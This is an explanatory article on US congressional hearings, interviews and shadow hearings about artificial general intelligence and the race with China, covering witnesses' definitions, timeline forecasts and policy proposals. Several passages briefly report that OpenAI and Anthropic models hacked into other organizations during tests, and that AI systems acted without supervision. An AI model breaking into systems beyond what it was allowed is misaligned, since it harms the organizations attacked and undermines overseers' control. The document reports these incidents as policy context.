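# Congressional testimony on artificial general intelligence and the US lead over China

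## How does Congress take testimony, and when did AGI and China become one subject?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI about as capable as human experts across most intellectual work. Since 2023, members of the US Congress and the witnesses they invite have increasingly discussed it as a contest with China. They have argued over which country will build the most capable systems first, how far ahead American companies are, and what the government should do to help them keep their lead. The proposals include tighter limits on chip sales, faster construction of data centers, safety rules for AI companies, and an agreement with Beijing.

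American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Nvidia, also American, is the leading designer of the chips they all want. The heads of several of these companies have testified, as have former national security officials, academics and advocates. Most of their testimony is public, but they gave it under quite different conditions.

### How a hearing works

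Congress does much of its work in committees, each responsible for a field such as science, banking or foreign affairs. The chair, who belongs to the majority party, calls hearings, sets their subjects and dates, and invites the witnesses. *Not If, But When*, the House Homeland Security Committee's notice for a hearing on 10 December 2026, lists the room, the time and four witnesses, and states that press and public may attend. In November 2025 that committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, invited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to discuss how Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used the company's AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *House committee invites Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025). If a witness declines, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear.

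House rules also let a committee's minority-party members call their own witnesses for at least one day of any hearing, if a majority of them ask before the hearing ends. They rarely need to use the rule because chairs usually negotiate and invite someone the minority wants, according to *House Committee Hearings* (2025) by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research office. The majority still controls the schedule and decides what is relevant, and panels often include just one witness chosen by the minority. *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), the official record of a September 2025 House Oversight Committee hearing, has the label "Minority Witness" beside one of three names, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution.

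Each witness normally submits a written statement in advance. Senate rules set the deadline at one day before the appearance, except in the Appropriations Committee, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026); House committees set their own. The written statement is usually fuller than the spoken one, which has to be short. Nancy Mace, who chaired the September 2025 hearing, told the witnesses that a light would turn yellow after four minutes and red after five. She also had them swear to tell the truth, which not every chair does. In June 2025 the chair of another House committee went straight from introducing his witnesses to their opening remarks.

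Members then take turns, usually with five minutes each for both questions and answers. Some House chairs call on members by seniority and others by order of arrival (Hudiburg 2025, *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings*). Staff often draft the questions. The format breaks up lines of argument. At Mace's hearing, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, asked the economist Samuel Hammond how the United States could "buy time" to rebuild its industry. Hammond answered that it should deny China the most advanced AI chips. Subramanyam acknowledged the point in a sentence and moved on to which jobs AI would create. Two turns later, another member returned to chips and asked where Nvidia had them made.

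After a hearing, members can submit written questions they did not get to ask, which Congress calls questions for the record. Mace gave members five legislative days to submit theirs. The printed hearing does not always include the replies. The record of Mace's hearing lists one set of questions, to Turner Lee, among documents that "may be available upon request".

### Interviews, briefings and shadow hearings

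Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, took part in two of the other formats in December 2026. One was a transcribed interview, which he gave behind closed doors on 1 December to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House's select committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party (the Select Committee). It lasted nearly 12 hours. CBS News, in *Read the full transcript of Jensen Huang's closed-door interview with House committees*, reported that the two chairmen and the two senior Democrats asked the questions, and that the committees released a 253-page transcript that Friday. In a transcribed interview, a few questioners can pursue one subject for hours without an audience, and the public learns the witness's answers only if the committee publishes them.

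Longer questioning does not always produce more information. Huang answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times by the committees' count, according to *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (KPBS, 2026). His public testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December covered similar topics. A classified session with the House Intelligence Committee was due the following week.

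In a closed briefing, officials or companies inform members privately, normally without a public transcript. By June 2026 one House cybersecurity subcommittee had held hearings as well as briefings and roundtables with the leading AI companies. Its chair, Andy Ogles, noted this in the transcript that Hendrix (2026) published in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. A roundtable is a looser discussion and can be franker. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes one that April at which Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the AI race might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

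A shadow hearing has witnesses, statements and questions like an ordinary hearing, but the minority party's members convene it alone. They have none of a committee's formal powers, so they cannot compel anyone to attend. In August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked into other organizations during tests, Greg Casar and 18 other House Democrats wanted the companies' chief executives to testify under oath. They had to write to the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and ask him to schedule hearings, as Common Dreams reported in *Progressive Caucus Chair Leads Demand for AI CEOs to Testify*. They could send OpenAI 23 questions with a deadline on their own, as described in Stanciuc (2026), *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*.

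The Select Committee's Democrats have repeatedly held shadow hearings. Their *Press Releases* page (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party Democrats) lists one on human rights in China on 15 September 2026, the day before the full committee's regular hearing on import controls. They held a virtual shadow hearing on AI on 23 September.

### The commission that advises Congress

News reports sometimes confuse the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission with the Select Committee. Congress created the commission in 2000. The party leaders in the House and Senate each appoint three of its twelve members, who are not legislators and cannot vote on bills. The commission holds hearings with outside experts and sends Congress an annual report with recommendations. The Select Committee, which the House set up in January 2023, consists of sitting representatives. It can investigate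 and question witnesses, but like the commission, it cannot send legislation to the floor.

In November 2024 the commission advised Congress to establish and fund a program to race to AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. The recommendation came two months before the release of the Chinese model that alarmed Congress, and seven months before members of the Select Committee took up AGI themselves at a hearing.

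### The terms witnesses use

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier in 2023 would be far behind it in 2026. Companies train and run these models with compute, meaning processing power, which comes mainly from specialised chips. Nvidia designs the best-known chips but does not manufacture them. Hammond told Mace's subcommittee that over 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips came from Taiwan.

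US export controls restrict foreign sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Debates over these controls often refer to chips by product name. The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, the H200 is considerably stronger, and Blackwell is a newer generation.

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The developer then cannot withdraw the model, and cannot easily see or stop what people do with it. Users of a closed model send their requests to the company's servers, where the company can monitor or refuse them.

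Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer puts many questions to a strong model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The second model gains some of the first one's ability at lower cost. Companies routinely do this with their own models. The dispute with China is over covertly distilling another company's models. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) notes that the White House and major American AI companies have accused Chinese firms of doing this.

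Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, with little or no human work. Hammond described it to the subcommittee as a feedback loop in which AI systems help build their own successors. He expected a large jump in capability if such systems outperformed the best human researchers, but acknowledged that shortages of compute, data and energy might still hold back progress. Much of the urgency in later testimony depends on how strong that loop would be.

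### The main hearings, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Committee | Title and question at issue | Witnesses, or member presiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Senate Judiciary, privacy and technology subcommittee | *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence*. Should Congress regulate AI, and how? | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Gary Marcus (New York University) |
| 22 June 2023 | House Science | *Artificial Intelligence: Advancing Innovation Towards the National Interest*. How can government support useful and trustworthy AI? | Jason Matheny, Shahin Farshchi, Clément Delangue, Rumman Chowdhury, Dewey Murdick |
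| 25 July 2023 | Senate Judiciary, same subcommittee | *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation*. Which dangers call for rules? | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell |
| 17 September 2024 | Senate Judiciary, same subcommittee | *Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives*. Can AI companies police themselves? | Helen Toner, William Saunders, David Evan Harris, Margaret Mitchell |
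| 8 April 2025 | House Science, research subcommittee | *DeepSeek: A Deep Dive*. What does a strong Chinese model mean for American leadership? | Adam Thierer, Gregory Allen, Julia Stoyanovich, Tim Fist |
| 8 May 2025 | Senate Commerce | *Winning the AI Race*. What do American companies need to stay ahead? | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Intrator (CoreWeave), Brad Smith (Microsoft) |
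| 25 June 2025 | Select Committee | *Algorithms and Authoritarians*. Why must American AI lead? | Thomas Mahnken, Mark Beall, Jack Clark (Anthropic) |
| 17 September 2025 | House Oversight, cybersecurity and technology subcommittee | *Shaping Tomorrow*. Where is AI heading, and what will it do to work? | Kinsey Fabrizio, Samuel Hammond, Nicol Turner Lee |
| 14 January 2026 | House Foreign Affairs | Should Nvidia sell H200 chips to China? | Matt Pottinger, among others |
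| 14 January 2026 | House Science, research subcommittee | How is the administration carrying out its AI Action Plan? | Michael Kratsios (White House) |
| Mid-March 2026 | House Homeland Security, cybersecurity subcommittee | What risks do Chinese AI and robots pose in US markets? | Max Fenkell (Scale AI), Matthew Malchano (Boston Dynamics), Michael Robbins, Rush Doshi |
| 16 April 2026 | Select Committee | *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*. How does China acquire frontier AI despite export controls? | Dmitri Alperovitch, Yusuf Mahmood, Kyle Chan |
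| 4 June 2026 | House Homeland Security, cybersecurity subcommittee | *The AI Security Landscape*. How do frontier models change cyber defense? | Sandra Joyce (Google), Chris Meserole, Jack Cable, Matthew Guariglia |
| 11 June 2026 | Senate Banking | *AI and the American Dream*. How can the US promote innovation and keep its lead? | Tim Scott, presiding |
| 21 July 2026 | House Intelligence | *25 Years After 9/11*. Are spy agencies protecting AI companies from China? | Frank Cilluffo, H.R. McMaster, Ben Buchanan, Seth Jones |
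| 23 September 2026 | Select Committee Democrats (shadow hearing, virtual) | Should the US and China agree to pace AI development? | Ro Khanna, presiding |
| 2 December 2026 | House Oversight | How should Congress respond to hacks by AI agents? | Morgan Plummer, Neil Chilson, among others |
| 3 December 2026 | Senate Banking | Has Nvidia kept its chips from reaching China illegally? | Jensen Huang (Nvidia) |
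| Early December 2026 | Select Committee Democrats (shadow hearing) | What do AGI and automated cyberattacks mean for rivalry with China? | Malo Bourgon, Ben Angel Chang, Janet Egan |

### From general oversight to the DeepSeek shock

The first of these hearings came six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the senators wanted to know what the technology was and whether it needed a regulator. Altman proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. China and AGI both came up that year, but mostly as separate subjects. In July 2023 Amodei urged Congress to secure the supply chain for AI chips, partly to preserve the American lead, while Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, discussed AGI mainly as a problem of keeping it under human control.

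China did not yet look like an immediate threat to that lead. In April 2025, Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, recalled telling another committee ten months earlier that America was fortunate because its innovators did not yet have to worry about a Chinese surprise on the scale of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957.

On 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem in steps before it answers. DeepSeek's app soon overtook ChatGPT as the most popular free download in American app stores. In the April hearing, which Hendrix and Lennett (2025) published in *Transcript*, Thierer listed what followed within two months: a stronger model from Alibaba, another from Tencent, and an AI agent from the startup Manus. He admitted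 that he was stunned by the speed.

Members of both parties called for American leadership but blamed different things for putting it at risk. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the full Science Committee, called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" and wanted lower taxes, cheaper energy and fewer barriers to private companies. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, agreed that Americans could no longer take their lead for granted, but criticized the administration for firing government scientists and ending research grants.

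The evidence was more mixed than the alarm over R1 suggested. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the hearing, described R1 as the first reasoning model from outside the United States. He said DeepSeek had reportedly distilled it from OpenAI's systems, which he took as a sign that Chinese developers still depended on American ones. He also cited a new open-weight model from Google that reportedly reached 98 percent of R1's performance at 3 percent of the cost. By those figures, an American company had nearly matched R1 within weeks. But R1 had weakened the assumption that Chinese companies could not come close. The worry in April was about user data, Chinese censorship and whose open-weight models the world would build on. None of the four members who made opening statements mentioned AGI.

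A month later the Senate Commerce Committee put the word "race" in the title of its hearing. Altman, who had asked for a licensing agency in 2023, now warned that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for American leadership.

### AGI reaches the China committee

AGI and China openly became one subject on 25 June 2025. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, then the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, played a clip from *The Matrix* of humans fighting an army of machines and said that this was a form of AGI. He defined AGI as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention. He then said China was "making an all-out push to dominate AGI", according to the committee's official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), but offered no evidence for that claim in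 his statement. He also announced a bill to require that AGI obey the law and share human values, and said that neither American nor Chinese AI should go on sale until it was known to be safe.

Not everyone at the hearing treated AGI and competition with China as one subject. The Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, opened by comparing AI with the space race and the Cold War, and never used the term AGI. Neither did Mahnken, a defense strategist, in his opening remarks. Beall, a former Pentagon official, distinguished a commercial and military contest with China from a race toward superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, called AI the "Manhattan Project of our generation", as Fox Business reported in *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*. The commission had made a similar comparison seven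 months earlier.

After that, AGI was no longer an unusual subject for a hearing. Mace raised it in her opening statement in September 2025, and Hammond told her subcommittee that every leading American AI company was explicitly trying to build it. But many of the 2026 hearings were about more immediate and concrete issues. The Select Committee's hearing on 16 April was about what its Democrats called a two-track campaign to acquire frontier AI (*Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing*, House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party Democrats, 2026). At the Senate Banking Committee in June, Jim Banks of Indiana said that no contest mattered more for America's future than beating China in AI (*US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, Quaggin, 2026), a view one can hold without believing that AGI is near or even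 possible.

The summer's hacking incidents then gave advocates of AI safety concrete examples to cite. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on 2 December Democrats on the House Oversight Committee promised investigations and new rules from January, while Republicans asked whether existing law was inadequate. That week Ro Khanna, who had succeeded Krishnamoorthi as the Select Committee's senior Democrat, held his shadow hearing. IANS's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI* reports that he called losing the AI race to China an economic and national security nightmare. He also asked for a verified global pause on AGI and recursive self-improvement, arguing that the story would end badly whether China or "the tech billionaires" got there first.

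## What did witnesses mean by AGI, and how soon did they say it would come?

In December 2026, Khanna asked for a pause on AGI. Krishnamoorthi had proposed a law to govern it about a year and a half earlier. The two Democrats meant slightly different things by the term, as did the witnesses, several of whom gave Congress dates for its arrival. How accurate those dates were depends partly on the definition used.

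### Four definitions

Helen Toner gave a House subcommittee one of the clearer definitions in May 2025. She works on AI and national security at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. In her testimony, published by CSET, she described AGI as what the frontier companies were trying to build and distinguished it from superintelligence, which they planned to build afterwards.

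A month later, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark testified before the Select Committee about "powerful AI" and did not define AGI. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) used "powerful AI" to mean a major advance on the systems of the day and compared it to a country full of geniuses. The comparison gives a sense of scale but no test for whether a particular system qualifies.

At the same hearing, Krishnamoorthi defined AGI as a system that can match human abilities and act on its own. His *Matrix* clip added hostility to people, which his definition neither mentioned nor implied. Khanna's definition, which IANS reported from his December shadow hearing, is the shortest and sets a higher bar for ability.

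People disagree about whether a model would count as AGI if it did the work of good lawyers, engineers and scientists as well as they do, but no better, and only when given a task.

| Speaker | Term | Wording | Does the model qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner, May 2025 | AGI | "as capable as human experts across a wide range of fields" | Yes |
| Clark, June 2025 | Powerful AI | "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Unclear. Many copies working together might |
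| Krishnamoorthi, June 2025 | AGI | "meets or exceeds human capabilities and can take action without human intervention" | No, because it waits for instructions |
| Khanna, December 2026 | AGI | "AI that exceeds human capabilities" | No, because it only equals the experts |

Khanna also didn't specify how many human capabilities the technology would have to exceed, and even a pocket calculator exceeds them at arithmetic. He presumably meant most or all kinds of work, since he went on to talk about a technology that could automate every job, but a law would have to specify that.

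The line between AGI and superintelligence is also unclear. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described superintelligence as models that exceed human-level intelligence, which is nearly what Khanna called AGI that same week. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now runs a research nonprofit, gave a much stronger definition in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), telling a Senate subcommittee that superintelligence meant AI better than the best humans at everything, and faster and cheaper as well. President Trump has started calling AI in general "super intelligence". The choice of definition affects what Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed permanent ban on superintelligence would cover. The ban could apply to a system only somewhat better than people under AP's definition, but only to one that surpassed the best humans in every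 field under Kokotajlo's.

At the June 2025 hearing, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official, where the red line was. Beall gave a more practical marker, the point at which an AGI-level system could build its own successors. Observers might still argue over how much of the work the system had done, but that question is narrower than whether the system equals a human being.

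### The dates they gave

Most of the forecasts were for AGI, or something close to it, before 2030. The table quotes the main ones.

| Speaker and date | What they forecast | Wording | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, quoted by Toner, May 2025 | AGI | "will probably get developed during this president's term" | 20 January 2029 |
| Clark, June 2025 | Powerful AI | "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027" | Now, or within months |
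| Samuel Hammond, September 2025 | AI scientists and mathematicians beyond human level | "now plausible", "by the year's end" | 31 December 2025 |
| Hammond, September 2025 | AI agents that can do a full workday's task | "roughly eight to 14 months" | May to November 2026 |
| Hammond, September 2025 | Human-level AI by 2029 | "I tend to lean toward that as a date" | 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, September 2026 | AI that does the whole AI research process | "about 50% chance by end of 2028" | 31 December 2028 |
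| Khanna, December 2026 | AGI | "by the end of next Congress, it may be a reality" | January 2029 |

Toner told the subcommittee that the heads of the frontier companies claimed they would probably reach AGI within two to five years, which from May 2025 means between 2027 and 2030. Besides Altman, she quoted Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said three to five years. She added that these dates might be too optimistic, but that AI of this kind would transform the economy and politics even if it came later.

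Khanna tied his forecast to the next Congress, which convenes on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*) and lasts two years. The deadlines for his, Altman's and Kokotajlo's forecasts are therefore within about three weeks of one another. The consensus is weaker than these dates suggest, because Altman said "probably", Khanna said "may", and Kokotajlo gave even odds on a different event, the automation of AI research.

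The transcript of Clark's 100-minute hearing before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party shows his forecast becoming firmer, then vaguer, then firm again. His written statement said only that powerful AI "could be buildable" by late 2026 or early 2027. But when Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked him about regulation, he answered that the end of 2026 "is when we expect truly transformative technology to arrive". He then told Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, that very powerful systems would come in "single-digit years". When Jill Tokuda of Hawaii asked whether AI companies should help pay for the infrastructure they use, Clark said that the country needed to be ready for a conversation about AI's effects on society in "3 or 4 years or so". Finally, he told Khanna that powerful AI "arrives at the end of 2026 or early 2027". Some of these answers are compatible,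 because society may take a few years to feel the effects of a new technology. But members who heard only one answer could have concluded that Congress had as little as 18 months or as much as most of a decade.

Beall was more cautious. He said nobody knew when AGI would arrive, and described a "San Francisco consensus" that very advanced systems might come sooner than anyone was prepared for. Thomas Mahnken, the defense strategist beside him, thought it difficult, if not impossible, to predict how AI would develop.

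In September 2025, Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, cited Clark's forecast to Nancy Mace's subcommittee as a sign of how soon transformative AI might come. Hammond himself favored a later date, 2029, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted for human-level AI in a 1999 book. Hammond thought current trends suggested that Kurzweil was "dead on".

Mace also asked Hammond about the singularity, the point at which recursive self-improvement makes the future impossible to predict. She said Elon Musk expected it as early as 2026. Hammond called that "pretty aggressive" but thought something like it would happen this decade. A few minutes later John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, said Hammond expected the singularity in 2026, and asked the other two witnesses for their dates. Nobody corrected him, and the mistake is in the House Oversight Committee's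 printed record.

### How the forecasts stand in December 2026

Hammond's workday forecast is the easiest to check because he showed how he reached it. METR, a research organization that tests how well AI systems work on their own, measures the tasks those systems can complete by how long they take skilled people. Hammond said that this task length was doubling every four to seven months and that OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached two hours and 17 minutes. Two more doublings would take eight to 14 months and bring it to a little over nine hours, which is more than a full working day.

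It happened sooner than forecast. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that February, at about 12 hours. The forecast clearly did not overestimate the pace of progress, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because METR had revised its tests in the meantime.

The measure has limits that Hammond did not mention to the subcommittee. METR's figure is the length of task that a model completes half the time. A worker who failed half the time would not pass for an expert, so a 12-hour score does not mean that a model can replace someone for a day. METR also considers its readings above 16 hours unreliable, because its current tasks are not suited to measuring systems that good. The best models now score near or above that level, so the measure can no longer show how fast they are improving.

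His forecast about AI scientists is much harder to judge. He said superhuman ones were "plausible" by the end of 2025, so he would not have been wrong if none appeared. He had some evidence, since Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and improves its own algorithms, had that year beaten a mathematical result that had stood for 47 years. Claims of much greater feats were still unconfirmed 11 months after his deadline. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported in November 2026 that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, believed he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Even if the proof, which nobody had yet verified, was correct, it would be the joint work of a model and a professional mathematician.

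The period Clark predicted has begun but not ended. His testimony included one measure of AI's ability when he testified. Anthropic had asked its models to speed up the training of another AI model, which is a small part of real AI research. By the company's own measurement, Claude Opus 4, its best model at the time, achieved a median speedup of 200 percent, compared with 400 percent for an experienced human engineer.

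AI has since taken over much of the programming. Kokotajlo told the Senate in September 2026 that AI now wrote almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) put the share at more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its products and systems that May. Neither figure shows that AI can run a research program, which also requires choosing worthwhile questions, designing experiments, and noticing when a result is wrong. Kokotajlo said the companies had only begun to train AI for the whole research process, and he put their chance of success by the end of 2028 at no better than even.

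Whether Clark's powerful AI has arrived depends on how it is defined. His literal definition required only a major advance, and today's frontier models are a major advance on those of June 2025. AP describes them as solving complex problems with many steps, independently and expertly, whereas two years ago people knew AI mainly for looking things up and making pictures. A country of geniuses would require much more. Khanna, who has every reason to stress the danger, still said in December that AGI "may seem futuristic today". Because Clark wrote "buildable" rather than "built", his forecast could come true inside a laboratory before anyone outside knew, so it will be hard to prove wrong even in the spring of 2027.

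The dates in the remaining forecasts are at least two years away, and experts disagree widely about them. Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China’s threats toward Taiwan* listed Musk and Hassabis among those who accept that AGI will arrive by 2029. It listed Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Andrew Ng, who founded Google Brain, among those who do not. Mace told her subcommittee that some experts thought AGI was a few years away, while others thought it was decades away or impossible. Some of her industry contacts had told her "a thousand days or 2,000 days", which would mean mid-2028 or early 2031.

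Turner Lee, the Democrats' witness at that hearing, was "far more skeptical" of AGI for the foreseeable future because too little was known. That is a good reason to distrust a precise date, but it is not evidence that AGI will come late. Kinsey Fabrizio of the Consumer Technology Association also expected a longer wait, and said that AI still needed people to supervise it. Her point is harder to rely on after the summer's hacking incidents. Systems can evidently act without supervision, though it is a separate question whether they can do so competently and safely.

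Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Hammond expected AI to remain uneven for years, able to prove new theorems while struggling with tasks people find trivial. He thought robots were many years away from outperforming humans at every physical task. The trend in task lengths supports an early date if AGI means matching experts at work done on a computer. But if it means exceeding people at everything, robotics alone could delay it well past 2029. In that case, Hammond could be right about theorems and software, and the skeptics could agree with him.

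### Why the date matters for policy

The policies witnesses recommended were closely related to when they expected AGI. Hammond, who expected human-level AI in four years, wanted the government to monitor frontier models in real time, tighten controls on chip exports and invest in research on keeping AI under control. Turner Lee, who doubted that AGI was close, asked for consumer protection, worker training, university research and more openness to immigrants. She warned that making leadership over China the main goal would push consumer protection aside.

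If AGI is two years away, the companies that build it will mostly use chips they have already bought or will buy soon, so a ban on selling chips to China could make a significant difference. The ban matters even more to anyone who thinks the first country to reach AGI will keep its advantage. If AGI is 20 years away, the ban matters less, because China has time to learn to make its own chips. Clark told the Select Committee that Chinese chipmakers were "multiple years" behind the leaders, and Mahnken said they would improve over time.

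Education, by contrast, would help too late on these timelines. A student who starts a four-year degree in the fall of 2027 will graduate in 2031, after every date in the table above. When McGuire asked whether America needed the best possible workforce to win, Hammond said yes, but wondered what a workforce would look like "when AIs can do everything". Hammond supported nuclear power, but did not expect new reactors before the 2030s, too late to help build AI that arrives in 2029. Education and nuclear power are both sensible investments over 20 years.

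Even the quick measures take time. Beall reminded the committee that the government had imposed chip controls in 2022 but took so long to enforce them that chips kept reaching China. If AGI is two years away, a new control that takes two years to work would do little about it.

Clark's recommendations fit poorly with his own timeline. Khanna asked him whether independent testing should be mandatory for some high-risk uses of AI. Clark said it was too early to decide, because industry and government first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year. That would have left Congress about six months, from June 2026 to the end of the year, to pass a law before the technology he was describing arrived, and Congress rarely legislates that fast. Clark's order of steps was reasonable, since a mandatory test is no use if nobody knows what to test for. But if he believed his date, he was proposing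 to rely on voluntary agreements when the technology arrived.

By late 2026 some advocates were demanding emergency action. Sanders called for treating AI development as a national emergency. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argued that the danger from automated AI research was too urgent for Congress to delay. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, gave Congress "maybe a year" to act. But Phil Aroneanu, director of the advocacy group Irreplaceable, told AP that halting frontier development would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good laws.

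Acting on a short timeline does harm if the timeline is wrong. Mahnken worried most that Americans would frighten themselves into moving too slowly, and rushed rules for a technology that then took 20 years to arrive could have that effect. Beall thought Congress would always act either too early or too late on something that changes exponentially. He, Clark and Hammond all wanted the government to get better at testing frontier models. Good tests would be useful whether AGI came in 2027 or 2047, and they would give Congress a better basis for decisions than witnesses' predictions.

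## Why is it called a race, and is China running the same one?

How soon AGI arrives matters more if another country might build it first. Most members who questioned witnesses about China assumed this could happen and called the contest a race, but they did not all mean the same race. A country could win one version and lose another, and a policy that helps in one can do harm in another.

### Weapons, bombs and a long standoff

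Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calls the AI competition with China an arms race. He told a breakfast meeting that he would not sell China a fighter jet or an Abrams tank and wanted similar caution about advanced chips, according to Ripon Society's *Saying America is in an AI Arms Race, Mast Leads Effort* (2026). For Mast, winning means military superiority. He said in January 2026 that AI could decide "who sees first, who decides first, and who strikes first", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026). His AI Overwatch bill would have Congress review exports of advanced chips much as it already reviews foreign weapons sales.

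The comparison with weapons is strained, because the same chip can help design a drug or guide a drone. Mast admitted that not every chip sale was a military sale, but said many were because companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent worked for the Chinese military.

Pottinger (2026), in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, described a larger prize to the same committee. Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, said the winner would control "the means to lead in virtually all technologies, military and commercial". No single event would mark that victory, which he described as partly a matter of wearing the opponent down. He said American research on missile defense had rattled the Soviet Union in the 1980s, and that China's rulers were now welcome to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to stay in second place. Neither he nor Mast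 relied on AGI, since their case holds if AI merely keeps getting more useful to armies and companies.

Being ahead in an arms race does not guarantee peace. At a June 2025 hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Zach Nunn described a Chinese system called AI Commander, which he said could generate 10,000 battle plans in under a minute. Thomas Mahnken then said that China's military treats war as a science and looks for the perfect answer. He was more worried that Chinese leaders would wrongly think such a system worked than that it would work. He said it might be a great way for them to "not win a war but get into a war".

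Nunn called AI both a new Cold War and the Manhattan Project of his generation, but the two comparisons imply different endings. The Manhattan Project produced a working bomb in about three years, while the Cold War lasted more than four decades, until the Soviet Union collapsed. Nunn's examples fit the Cold War better. He worried about Zhipu, a Beijing company that he said wanted to lock emerging markets into Chinese systems and standards before Western companies got there. Winning would mean keeping China from becoming the leader in those markets by default.

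Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, took the Manhattan Project more literally. He told the same hearing that the United States and China were racing to build superintelligence as America and Nazi Germany had raced to build the bomb. In his account, the race ends when one country gets there, and that country would probably become the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else.

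The history is less encouraging than Torres made it sound. German officials decided in 1942 against an all-out effort to build a bomb. Allied investigators only established how little progress Germany had made late in the war, and by then the United States was racing an opponent that had largely dropped out. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted only four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, and it did not allow Washington to dictate terms to Moscow.

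When Torres asked Jack Clark whether the Manhattan Project was the right comparison, Clark said it failed in one important way, because the government created the Manhattan Project, whereas private companies had built frontier AI and still controlled it. He thought the comparison was useful for one purpose, showing that the energy and computing power for the most sensitive systems should be in the United States. The commission that proposed a national AGI program modeled on the Manhattan Project had gone much further.

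### A market to win and a danger to survive

Kratsios (2026), who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, seems to have a different contest in mind, over whose technology other countries use. He told a House subcommittee in January that the administration wanted American companies to sell other countries a full AI "stack", meaning everything needed to run AI, from chips and data centers to models and applications. Those countries could then develop their own AI on American technology. New Kerala's *Trump's Science adviser warns China closing AI gap, urges Congress to act* quotes him as saying that the American stack could become "the dominant stack worldwide". The previous September, the chairman of a Senate subcommittee had similarly said that AI had to spread across the globe "within a US led technology ecosystem", according to Tech Policy Press' *White House Office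 of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies*.

Winning this contest means having more governments, companies and developers build on American technology than on Chinese technology. Anyone can measure that market share today. It is also easier to lose than a monopoly on superintelligence, because a company that uses one model can often switch to another.

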